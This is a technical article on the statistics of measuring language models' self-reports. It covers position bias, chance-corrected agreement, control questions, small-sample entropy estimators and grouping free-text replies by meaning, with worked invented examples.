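People can answer meaningless questions consistently. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes experiments in which the psychologist Andrew Maul replaced "intelligence" in a questionnaire with the invented word "gavagai". Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items of a scale correlate and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91. It was 0.96 both for items made of Latin filler text and for items that consisted only of a number.

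When Arias et al. repeated the "gavagai" study, 81% of the 610 participants had given the word a meaning, which may explain much of the consistency. They also tested a scale of invented adjectives and found three groups of participants, which resembled people who choose the midpoint, people who disagree with everything and people who answer at random.

Language models have similar habits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire at temperature zero, and five gave the same number to every item. Those five would pass any exact retest, but their answers carry no information about personality.

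To separate habit from content, Meyer and colleagues used pairs of opposites, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Let F be the average rating of the items that indicate the trait, R the average rating of their opposites and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that gives both kinds of item a 4 has a trait score of 3 (the midpoint) and a bias of 1. A model that gives 4 to the first kind and 2 to the second has a trait score of 4 and no bias. Across the 56 models, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

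A model can also habitually favor an option because of its position. *SCOPE* (2025) found that several models, including the ChatGPT and Llama models it tested, chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards the third. These models are now old, so the position preferences of current models need to be tested separately.

Suppose a model picks the first of two options on a blank item 70% of the time. If the options stay in the same order, two runs match by chance with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the second run reverses the order, the habit of picking the first option produces opposite answers, and the chance of a match falls to 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. For an observed agreement of 60%, the chance-corrected agreement, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), is then 0.05 in the first case and 0.31 in the second.

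A blank item probably exaggerates a model's position bias. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that traces this bias to cases where a model is unsure between its top choices. A blank item has no content on which to base an answer, so the baseline is likely to be too high for items on which the model has a firm answer.

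A model may also favor a particular label rather than a position. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing labels such as "A" and "B" reduced a measure of GPT-3.5's bias from 5.5 to 1.0. A content-free test therefore has to vary labels and positions separately.

### Matched questions about something else

A model that gives the same answer about its feelings in 95% of retests may be just as consistent on any open question that is hard to check. To check this, a researcher can pair each question about the model with a matched question that has the same options and about the same length but a different subject. For example, "Do you enjoy solving puzzles?" could go with "Do crows enjoy solving puzzles?" The researcher then computes the same statistic for both sets and looks at the difference.

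Detecting small differences takes many items. If 95 of 100 self-report items match and 93 of 100 control items do, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points.

Factual questions make poor controls for stability because models can usually answer them correctly. They are better suited to detecting a general drift towards "yes". *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models can detect a concept inserted into their internal processing. The insertion might make a model say "yes" more often, so the researchers also asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" They included six questions without a correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and the model said "yes" to these about half the time. Those six are more like a question about feelings. Balani and Panda used philosophical questions as controls for the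 same reason.

It also matters who the control question is about. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models the exact items from behavioural tests and asked them to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure. These predictions correlated with the models' measured behaviour at 0.24, no better than the 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general".

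Models did estimate lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results concern accuracy, but the same control would show whether a repeatable answer is specific to the model.

Another possible control is to have the model answer as a person. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) did this with statements about distress in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. The quarter of models that claimed the least distress had an average endorsement of 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a person. For the quarter that claimed the most, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58. The first group's low scores therefore seem to come from asking the models about themselves.

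### Other models' answers

If many unrelated models deny having feelings, their agreement may look like independent confirmation. Suppose two models each deny 95% of items, and their denials are unrelated. They agree with probability

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Two unrelated stock answers would therefore also produce agreement on 90 of 100 items, so this agreement is weak evidence that the models share a state. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes the same calculation for test scores, where two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions.

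This baseline still treats all items alike, although nearly every model denies certain items. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) computes chance agreement separately for each question, using the answers of models outside the pair. For a similar calculation with self-reports, suppose models in general deny 90 of the 100 items with probability 0.99 and the other ten with probability 0.59, which is still 95% overall. Two models answering independently at these rates agree on 93.4% of items on average. A pair that agrees on 94% scores 0.37 against the first baseline and only 0.09 against the second.

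Unrelated models are also hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates, and the errors of single answers from different models correlated at 0.591. With n answers and an average correlation r, the equivalent number of independent answers is

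n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Thirty models with r = 0.591 are then equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. In that study, models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models of different families. The two results may differ because one concerns multiple-choice answers and the other numerical estimates. Until someone measures the correlation for self-reports, a researcher can't assume that models from different developers are independent.

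A cross-model baseline removes whatever the models have in common, so it can only show what is particular to one model or one pair. If all the models deny having feelings because none of them has any, the baseline discards that correct denial along with any phrases they all learned.

### Adding a "cannot say" option

Adding a third option to a yes/no questionnaire changes every baseline. Suppose the model in set A answered "no" to the same 94 items in both runs, and now changes half of those 188 answers to "cannot say". It might do this for the same 47 items in both runs, or it might choose the items at random in each run.

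| Set A (invented) | Yes/no only | "Cannot say" on the same items | "Cannot say" at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Chance, uniform | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance, own marginals | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

The last two columns have the same shares of each answer and therefore the same chance terms. Kappa rises from 0.26 to 0.91 in the middle column because the model repeatably separates items it denies from items it declines to judge, a distinction the yes/no format could not record.

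A "cannot say" option changes the other baselines too. It is the sensible reply to a blank item, so the item no longer reveals a preference for a position or label. If one of the two models that each deny 95% of items changes half of its denials to "cannot say", their chance agreement falls from 90.5% to about 45%, although neither model claims more feelings than before.

The position of the abstention option in the list can decide whether a model chooses it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* tested a model on ambiguous questions, presenting each question with its three answer options in all three rotated orders. Using a single order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between abstaining and answering on 7.8% of the items when only the order changed.

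## How is answer entropy estimated from a few samples?

Kappa and alpha need many items, so a researcher who has asked a model one question 20 times usually measures the spread of the answers with entropy instead. Entropy computed from a few answers is too low on average, largely because rare answers often don't appear.

### Entropy and simpler measures of spread

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 in his mathematical theory of communication. An answer with probability p has a surprise of −ln p, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Entropy is the average surprise:

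H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For K possible answers, it is at most ln K nats, which it reaches when all K are equally likely.

In set B, wording 1 received 18 "no" answers and 2 "unsure", so its entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33 nats. Wording 2 received 14 "no", 4 "unsure" and 2 "yes".

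| Measure | Calculation | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | −Σ p ln p | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Normalised entropy | H / ln K | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | e^H | 1.38 | 2.23 |
| Modal share | Share of the commonest answer | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise agreement | Matching pairs / all pairs | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Normalised entropy divides entropy by ln K to put questions with different numbers of options on one scale. K has to be the number of options offered, even if some never appear in the answers. None of the answers to wording 1 was "yes", so counting only the options that appeared would mean dividing by ln 2 instead of ln 3, which would raise its normalised entropy from 0.30 to 0.47.

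Perplexity is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy, so the answers to wording 2 are spread about as widely as 2.2 equally likely answers. PERSIST applied the same idea to the words a model writes.

The modal share doesn't depend on how the other answers divide. If 70% of answers are "no", the entropy is 0.61 when the rest are all "unsure" and 0.82 when they split evenly between "unsure" and "yes". Pairwise agreement depends on all the answers, but it is determined mostly by the common ones.

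Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used normalised entropy to measure how much a model's answers vary. They had GPT-4o answer survey questions as a described person, sampling 50 answers at temperature 1 for each of 100 combinations of person and question. Entropy averaged 9% of the maximum for five options. In 57 combinations all 50 answers were the same, so their entropy was zero and the other 43 averaged about 21%.

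### Why the estimate is too low

The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, is calculated by using the observed share of each answer in the entropy formula in place of its true probability. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and is asked twice, the two answers match half the time, and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is 0.69, the true value. The average estimate is therefore 0.35, half the true value.

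The observed shares are correct on average, but the entropy curve bends downward, so random errors in the shares lower the estimate more than they raise it. A short calculation gives the approximate size of the bias. Let p_k be the true probability of answer k and q_k its share in n runs. Near p_k,

−q_k ln q_k ≈ −p_k ln p_k − (1 + ln p_k)(q_k − p_k) − (q_k − p_k)² / (2p_k)

The second term averages zero because q_k equals p_k on average. The average of (q_k − p_k)² is p_k(1 − p_k)/n, so the last term averages −(1 − p_k)/(2n). Adding up the K answers gives

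bias ≈ −(K − 1) / (2n)

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives a full proof. The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2n) to the plug-in estimate. According to *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023), it leaves out later terms because they depend on the unknown true probabilities.

Sources define K differently. Arora and colleagues use the number of possible answers, while *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) uses the number of distinct answers that occurred. For wording 1, the corrected entropy is 0.38 with the three possible answers and 0.35 with the two observed. For wording 2, it is 0.85 either way.

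With very few runs, the correction can be as large as the quantity it corrects. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), a study of how a model's answers settle as it reasons, took five samples at each step. The correction is then 0.1 nats when there are two distinct answers and 0.4 when there are five. If two steps have the same number of distinct answers, the correction doesn't change the difference in entropy between them.

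### Ten identical answers

Suppose a model's true probabilities are 90% "no", 5% "unsure" and 5% "yes", which gives an entropy of 0.39 nats. In about 35% of samples of ten, every answer is "no" (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the plug-in estimate is zero. The estimate averages 0.29 nats across all possible samples of ten.

The Miller–Madow correction doesn't change the estimate for the ten identical answers if K is the number of distinct answers observed, because K − 1 is then zero. If K is 3, the correction raises the average estimate over all samples to 0.39, but it also gives ten identical answers an entropy of 0.10, even when they come from a model that always answers "no".

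Adding imaginary answers to the data has a similar drawback. With one extra answer for each of the three options, ten "no" answers become 11 "no", 1 "unsure" and 1 "yes", which gives an entropy of 0.54. Most of that value comes from the analyst's choice of how many answers to add. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* warns that a poor choice of extra counts can give a worse estimate than the plug-in method.

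It is more informative to report how common an unseen answer could still be. An answer with probability p is absent from n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an answer never occurs, the 95% upper bound on its probability is 26% for 10 runs, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100 (the approximation 3/n gives 30%, 15% and 3%). "Yes" never occurred in the 20 runs with wording 1, but its probability could still be as high as 14%. A researcher needs about 300 runs without an answer to conclude that the model gives it less than 1% of the time.

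If all ten answers are "no", the 26% bound applies to the combined probability of all other answers. If two other options each had a probability of 13%, the entropy would be 0.75 nats, nearly as much as the plug-in value for wording 2. "Entropy 0 (10 runs)" is therefore compatible with a fairly unstable answer. Jang and colleagues' 50 identical answers are stronger evidence of stability, because they limit the combined probability of all other answers to about 6% for any one combination of person and question.

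### Good–Turing coverage and the Chao–Shen estimator

When the possible answers are not known in advance, as with one-word answers to an open question, K is unknown as well. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much probability belongs to unseen answers while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If many answers occurred exactly once, there are probably others that have not occurred yet. With f₁ answers seen exactly once in n runs, the estimated coverage is

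C = 1 − f₁/n

Coverage is the total probability of the answers already seen. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as the fraction of possible categories seen, which is a different quantity. If a model has 20 possible answers and the three seen so far have a total probability of 0.95, coverage is 0.95 but the fraction seen is 0.15.

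The Chao–Shen estimator uses coverage in two steps. It first multiplies each observed share by C, to leave room for the unseen answers. It then divides each answer's contribution by the chance that an answer of that probability would occur at least once in n runs, so that the rare answers that did occur also represent the ones that did not:

H_CS = −Σ_k r_k ln r_k / (1 − (1 − r_k)ⁿ), with r_k = C × q_k

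In an invented example, a researcher asks a model ten times for the one word that describes it best. Two of its answers appear only once each, so C = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

| Answer | Runs | r | −r ln r | Chance of occurring | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 6 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| curious | 2 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| careful | 1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
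| calm | 1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |

The contributions add up to 1.42 nats. The plug-in estimate is 1.09, and Miller–Madow with the four observed answers gives 1.24.

McCabe and colleagues tested the Chao–Shen estimator on five language models and four sets of questions. They grouped free-text answers by meaning, then compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100. Chao–Shen had a smaller average squared error than the plug-in estimate in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the error from 0.68 to 0.56 on one set and from 1.68 to 1.06 on another. The reference value is probably somewhat low too, because even 100 samples can miss rare answers.

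Neither correction can recover information that the sample lacks. If all ten answers are the same, f₁ is 0, coverage is 1 and Chao–Shen gives an entropy of zero. If every answer is different, C is 0 and the formula breaks down, so Arora and colleagues lower f₁ by one. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of small neural networks, estimated information from samples in which most observations were unique. Miller–Madow produced impossible negative values. The coverage-based corrections hardly moved the plug-in estimate from its ceiling, an error that is harder to notice than a negative value.

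Arora and colleagues compared estimators on simulated distributions drawn uniformly from all possible ones. With ten samples, Miller–Madow had the smallest average error when there were five categories, and Chao–Shen did when there were 100 or more. This ranking may not apply to stock answers, whose distributions are much more lopsided. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) proves an error bound for Miller–Madow that requires at least 15 samples per category, or 45 runs for a question with three options.

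### Why pairwise agreement has no such bias

Two independent runs give the same answer with probability Σ p_k², so the share of matching pairs averages Σ p_k² whether there are 2 runs or 200. For the model with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, that average is 0.815. The researcher has to count only pairs of different runs. Summing the squares of the observed shares also pairs each run with itself, which gives 0.82 instead of 0.81 for wording 1.

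No statistic computed from a fixed number of runs is an unbiased estimator of entropy. The expected value of any such statistic is a polynomial in the answer probabilities p_k, and entropy contains a logarithm, so the two cannot be equal for every set of probabilities. Σ p_k² is a polynomial, so it can be estimated without bias from a few runs. Ma and Yang's *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) describes entropy estimators that replace entropy with a polynomial close to it, which can be estimated without bias.

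This makes pairwise agreement the safer statistic with five or ten runs, although a single estimate can still be far off. Entropy is more sensitive to rare answers, but this helps only with enough runs for those answers to appear.

### Unequal numbers of usable answers

The bias depends on n, so two conditions with different numbers of usable answers can seem to differ even when the model behaves identically in both. Suppose the model with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% is run 40 times under each of two system prompts, but 30 of the replies under the second prompt are unusable. The plug-in entropy averages 0.37 for the first prompt and 0.29 for the second, so the second seems to make the model steadier. Averaging over 100 items reduces the random error but does not remove the false difference of 0.08.

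Small samples have also led linguists to underestimate entropy. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how strongly the grammatical gender of nouns is associated with the adjectives used beside them. The original study measured this association by subtracting one entropy from another. It estimated the second from smaller subsets of the data and so underestimated it more, which inflated the difference. With a better estimator, the normalised association fell from 20.0% to 11.4% in Italian and from 45.3% to 34.8% in Arabic. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

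The most reliable remedy is to collect the same number of usable answers in each condition and report how many attempts that took. If more runs are too expensive, the researcher can draw 10 of the 40 usable answers at random, compute their entropy, and average it over a thousand such draws. In the example, this lowers the first prompt's average to 0.29, the same as the second's. Both averages are still too low, but they can be compared fairly.

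The Miller–Madow correction also helps if K is known. With K = 3, it brings both averages to 0.39. With the observed number of answers in place of K, it gives 0.39 and 0.33, because the smaller sample is more likely to miss an answer.

The bootstrap is a poor way to measure the uncertainty of an entropy estimate when all the sampled answers are identical. Resampling ten identical answers with replacement always gives ten identical answers, so the 95% interval for entropy runs from zero to zero.

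Even with equal sample sizes, selective refusals can make entropy too low, just as they can make alpha too high. Counting refusal as a separate answer keeps all 40 runs, but the entropy then also reflects whether the model answers at all.

### Reading the probabilities from the model

Sampling error disappears if the researcher can read the answer probabilities directly, as Contreras did for seven models. Commercial providers limit this access. In mid-2025, *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's interface returned probabilities for only the five most probable tokens and that Gemini's returned no probabilities. Five tokens may not cover a three-option question, because "No", "no" and "NO" can each be a separate token.

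Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, shows what an exact calculation involves. The study asked 18 families of downloadable models for a random number and computed the probability of each number from 1 to N:

P(answer) = Σ over spellings [probability of its tokens × probability of stopping there]

The sum is over spellings with and without a leading space, which are usually different tokens. The stopping probability is needed because "1" is also the beginning of "17". Similarly, "No" can begin "No, but I sometimes describe my processing that way", so the probability of the first token overstates the probability of a plain denial.

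Ansari checked the method in only one setting, against 5,000 sampled replies from one small Qwen model. The most probable number had a computed probability of 0.579 among valid answers and a sampled share of 0.587.

Only about 15% of that model's replies were a bare number. Ansari reports this figure, the total probability of valid answers, for every model. Among the instruction-tuned models and prompts kept for the main analysis, it ranged from 0.21 to almost 1 for numbers up to 30. A self-report study that rescales the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unsure" to add up to 1 would hide an equally large share of replies that choose none of them. This was a minor problem in *Don't Ask*, where small models rated their states from 0 to 9. The ten digits received 99.9% of the first-token probability on average and at least 72% in every case.

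Models that reason before answering are harder to measure. Qwen3-0.6B almost always begins its reply with a marker that opens its reasoning, so the probability that the first token is a digit is practically zero. Ansari therefore switched the reasoning off.

The answer probabilities read after the reasoning apply only to that chain of reasoning. Suppose half of a model's chains lead to "yes" with probability 0.98 and the other half lead to "no" with probability 0.98. The entropy within each chain is 0.10 nats, but "yes" and "no" are equally common over full replies, so the entropy over full replies is 0.69 nats. Estimating that entropy requires sampling many chains, which reintroduces sampling error.

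Provider settings can widen the gap further. Many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling, though Ansari found that this usually makes a small difference at temperature 1. Parikh found that many commercial models ignore the requested temperature, so a researcher may not know which distribution the replies come from.

### What entropy leaves out

Entropy ignores the order of the categories. A model that rates a statement 4 in half of its runs and 5 in the other half has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does a model that gives 1 and 5 equally often. For ratings, the standard deviation distinguishes the two cases.

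Entropy also ignores which answer is most common. Eighteen "yes" answers and two "unsure" answers have the same entropy as the answers to wording 1, although the model would be claiming the trait instead of denying it. A report therefore has to give the share of each answer alongside the entropy.

Entropy under a single wording or option order does not include variation between wordings or orders. Gemma 4's choices in Foster's game have an entropy of zero within each listing order, but pooling the orders gives 0.69, the same as random choices. For set B, the pooled entropy is 0.61 and the average of the two separate values is 0.56, so most of the variation is within wordings. Jang and colleagues changed the phrasing and the order of the options from call to call, which made the simulated people's answers vary more and brought the results 21% closer to those of a real survey.

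## How can free-text answers be grouped by meaning?

Entropy is calculated over categories, but free-text replies don't come sorted into categories. If twenty differently worded denials each count as a separate category, the entropy is ln 20, the highest possible value for twenty replies. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping replies that mean the same thing before counting them.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method with an example question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two answers that name Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

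### The four steps

1. Ask the question several times, usually ten, each time in a fresh conversation.
2. Give two replies, together with the question, to a program that judges entailment. It returns "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Swap the replies and judge again. The replies mean the same only if both verdicts are "entailment".
3. Go through the replies in order. Compare each one with the first member of every existing group, put it in the first group that matches, and start a new group if none does.
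4. Compute the entropy over the groups, with p_g as the probability of group g.

The judge must be given the question because an answer such as "No" has no definite meaning without it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used a small model trained to recognise entailment. They labelled 300 answers themselves, and the model's judgments matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. If the lower rate held for every pair, the model would misjudge about three of the 45 pairs among ten answers.

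Kuhn and colleagues calculate p_g by adding up the token probabilities of the replies in the group. The later paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also estimates p_g as the share of replies in each group, which works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. McCabe and colleagues found that the two methods assign almost the same probabilities to the groups.

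The goal of both original papers was to detect wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues looked for confabulations, which they define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Across the 30 combinations of models and question sets they tested, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy computed from the exact wordings.

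That test depends only on how the method ranks questions. A grouping rule that added 0.3 nats to every question's entropy would do equally well on it. In a study of self-reports, the entropy value is the result, so the same error would make a stable model look unstable.

### Six replies to one question

These six replies are invented.

| | Reply to "Do you have feelings?" |
|---|---|
| 1 | No, I don't have feelings. |
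| 2 | No. I'm a program that predicts text, so I have no feelings. |
| 3 | I don't have feelings the way people do. |
| 4 | I may have something like feelings. |
| 5 | I can't know whether I have feelings. |
| 6 | I can't rule out having something like feelings. |

Suppose the judge finds entailment in both directions for pairs 1–3, 3–4, 3–6 and 4–6. It also finds that reply 2 entails replies 1 and 3, and that reply 5 entails replies 4 and 6, but it labels the reverse direction "neutral" in each case. It finds no entailment in the remaining seven pairs.

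The two-way rule puts replies 1 and 2 in separate groups, though most readers would group them together. Reply 2 gives a reason that reply 1 lacks, so reply 1 does not entail it. Farquhar and colleagues report the same problem with a question about when a television service was launched. Some answers gave the year and others the exact day, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

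The rule also groups replies 4 and 6, because something that may be true can't be ruled out. Some readers would separate them, because reply 4 sounds like a tentative claim to have feelings and reply 6 sounds like a refusal to commit either way.

Reply 3 causes a different problem because it can be read two ways. Next to reply 1, it looks like a polite denial. Next to reply 4, it looks like a denial of human feelings only, which leaves room for something similar. A judge that sees two replies at a time may match 3 with both 1 and 4 but still reject a match between 1 and 4. When this happens, sameness isn't transitive, so comparing each reply with only the first member of a group makes the groups depend on which reply comes first.

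| Rule | Reply processed first | Groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (entailment both ways) | 1 | {1, 3} {4, 6} {2} {5} | 1.33 |
| Strict | 3 | {1, 3, 4, 6} {2} {5} | 0.87 |
| Strict | 4 | {3, 4, 6} {1} {2} {5} | 1.24 |
| Loose (entailment one way, no contradiction) | 1 | {1, 2, 3} {4, 5, 6} | 0.69 |
| Loose | 3 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} {5} | 0.45 |
| Loose | 4 | {3, 4, 5, 6} {1, 2} | 0.64 |
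| Stance, assigned by a reader | any | {1, 2, 3} {4} {5, 6} | 1.01 |

Under the strict rule, a random order of the replies gives 0.87 a quarter of the time, 1.33 a quarter of the time and 1.24 half the time. If reply 3 comes first, a flat denial and a tentative claim end up in the same group.

A researcher can shuffle the replies many times and report the average entropy and its range. Another option is to skip grouping and report the share of pairs that match, which is 4 of 15 (0.27) under the strict rule and 8 of 15 (0.53) under the loose one. This share does not assume transitivity or depend on order, and like pairwise agreement for ordinary categories, it has no small-sample bias. But it requires a verdict on every pair, which for 20 replies means 380 calls to the judge.

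### Strict rules, loose rules and stance

Under the loose rule, a reply can include an extra reason without starting a new group, which suits models that vary their explanations. But the rule also merges specific claims with vaguer ones. For example, it treats "I feel curious when I solve puzzles" and "I have feelings of some kind" as the same answer because the first entails the second.

Grouping by stance replaces the pairwise verdicts with one label per reply, such as "denies", "tentatively claims" or "undecided". *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) argues more generally that users can define sameness to fit their purpose, for example by grouping legal documents by strategy. Each reply gets its label independently, so order and transitivity no longer matter. The researcher also knows the number of categories, K, in advance and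 can apply the Miller–Madow correction without guessing it.

Researchers can still measure how the reasons vary by grouping replies more finely within each stance. The entropy of the finer grouping equals the entropy of the stances plus the average entropy within each stance, weighted by the stance's share of replies. For example, a grouping that also separates reply 2 from the other denials, and reply 5 from reply 6, has an entropy of 1.56 nats, of which 1.01 comes from differences in stance and 0.55 from differences within a stance. When the entropy between stances is low and the entropy within them is high, the model keeps its position but changes its reasons.

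Some replies fit two labels, such as "I don't think so, but I can't be sure." *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) acknowledges that a text may belong to more than one meaning group but, like Kuhn's team, assigns each text to only one. Giving mixed replies their own label avoids confusing ambiguity with variation. If this reply were counted as half a denial and half undecided, a model that gave it every time would get an entropy of 0.69 nats even though its answer never changed.

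Long replies are even harder to group, because two paragraphs can agree on one point and differ on another. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that scores how relevant the sentences of two replies are to each other, and reports that it works better than two-way entailment on long sentences. For GPT-4's short biographies, Farquhar and colleagues broke each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. In a self-report study, these questions would be new items. For example, a model that was asked about its feelings might then answer "Do you lack a body?" consistently, but this would be little evidence that its original reply was stable.

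### Too few samples and too many groups

Entropy estimates from small samples are biased even when the grouping is perfect. McCabe and colleagues illustrate how easily ten replies can miss a meaning with an example in which the second meaning is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest would appear less than once in ten replies on average. In their experiments, the plug-in version of semantic entropy and the version that uses token probabilities both fell below the 100-sample reference, by about the same amount.

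Their remedy starts by estimating how many meanings there are in total. One estimate uses the number of groups seen, k, and the number of groups seen exactly once, f₁:

S = k × n / (n − f₁)

Another estimate treats the replies as a network in which each link is weighted by the judge's probability that the two replies entail each other. An eigenvalue calculation on this network gives an approximate number of clusters, which may not be a whole number. The hybrid method takes the larger of the two estimates as S and replaces the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula with k/S. When the first estimate is larger, k/S equals 1 − f₁/n and the result is the ordinary Chao–Shen value, so the hybrid method can improve on Chao–Shen only when the network estimate is larger.

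The hybrid had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, its errors were 0.45 and 0.80, compared with 0.56 and 1.06 for Chao–Shen.

It overshot badly on three questions. In each, the model's replies had only two meanings, one of them very rare, and the rare one happened to appear among the first ten replies. Stock answers are likely to show this pattern. Suppose a model denies having feelings 99% of the time and hedges 1% of the time, for a true entropy of 0.06 nats. About 9% of samples of ten contain exactly one hedge. For such a sample, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53. The hybrid matches the Chao–Shen estimate unless the network suggests more groups.

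McCabe and colleagues point out that a judge that splits replies too readily also raises the entropy. This pushes the estimate in the opposite direction from the small-sample bias, but the two errors may not cancel out.

One comparison of grouping methods used GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions, each asked 100 times. One person sorted the answers by meaning. The table gives results for questions whose answers had more than one meaning. Pair agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the method and the person agree about whether the two answers belong together. Normalised mutual information is 1 when the two groupings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

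| Grouping method | Pair agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Two-way entailment, small entailment model without the question | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, narrow radius (0.05) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, wide radius (0.15) | 0.66 | 0.27 |

With a good radius, embeddings did almost as well as entailment. The paper also reports scores for questions whose answers all meant the same, but those scores are probably mislabeled, because the mutual information falls as the radius widens. A wider radius merges more answers, which should help if they all belong together.

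The questions were of the type "Name a continent on Earth." Answers like "Africa" and "Asia" are clearly different and come without hedging, so the small model could group them without seeing the question. It would have trouble doing the same with a bare "No" to a question about feelings.

### Newer grouping methods

Liu models the judge as fallible, labeling two texts "same" with probability p when they mean the same and with probability q when they do not. The method collects judgments on all pairs, instead of sorting replies one by one, and uses spectral clustering to find sets of texts that are densely linked to one another. A few wrong judgments then have little effect, and the order of the replies does not change the result. Liu proves that the estimated entropy approaches the true value as the number of texts grows, provided that the number of groups is known.

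Liu tested this on invented sentences that listed a man's hobbies in different orders, using six language models as judges. When p − q was above 0.4, the error in entropy was usually small. When it was lower, the error was mostly large, averaging 0.49 for one judge when the true entropy was 1.03. One weak judge labeled only 17% of matching pairs "same", and another gave that label to 77% of non-matching pairs.

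Liu's proof assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, but mistakes about hedges are likely to be systematic. If the judge treats every "I may have something like feelings" as equivalent to "I can't rule it out", collecting more replies makes the method more certain to merge the two. The simulated groups were also fairly even in size, with none below 20% of the texts. Groups of self-reports are often far more lopsided, and Liu's error bound grows as the smallest group shrinks. Liu also says the method doesn't handle texts that partly agree, as many hedged replies do.

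The newest alternative, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use entailment. It turns each reply, together with its question, into an embedding, then chooses a few replies as centres and assigns every other reply to the nearest one. It chooses the number of groups by comparing the spread within groups with the distance between them, and it rejects any grouping that contains a loose group. An analyst can read each group's central reply to see what the group represents.

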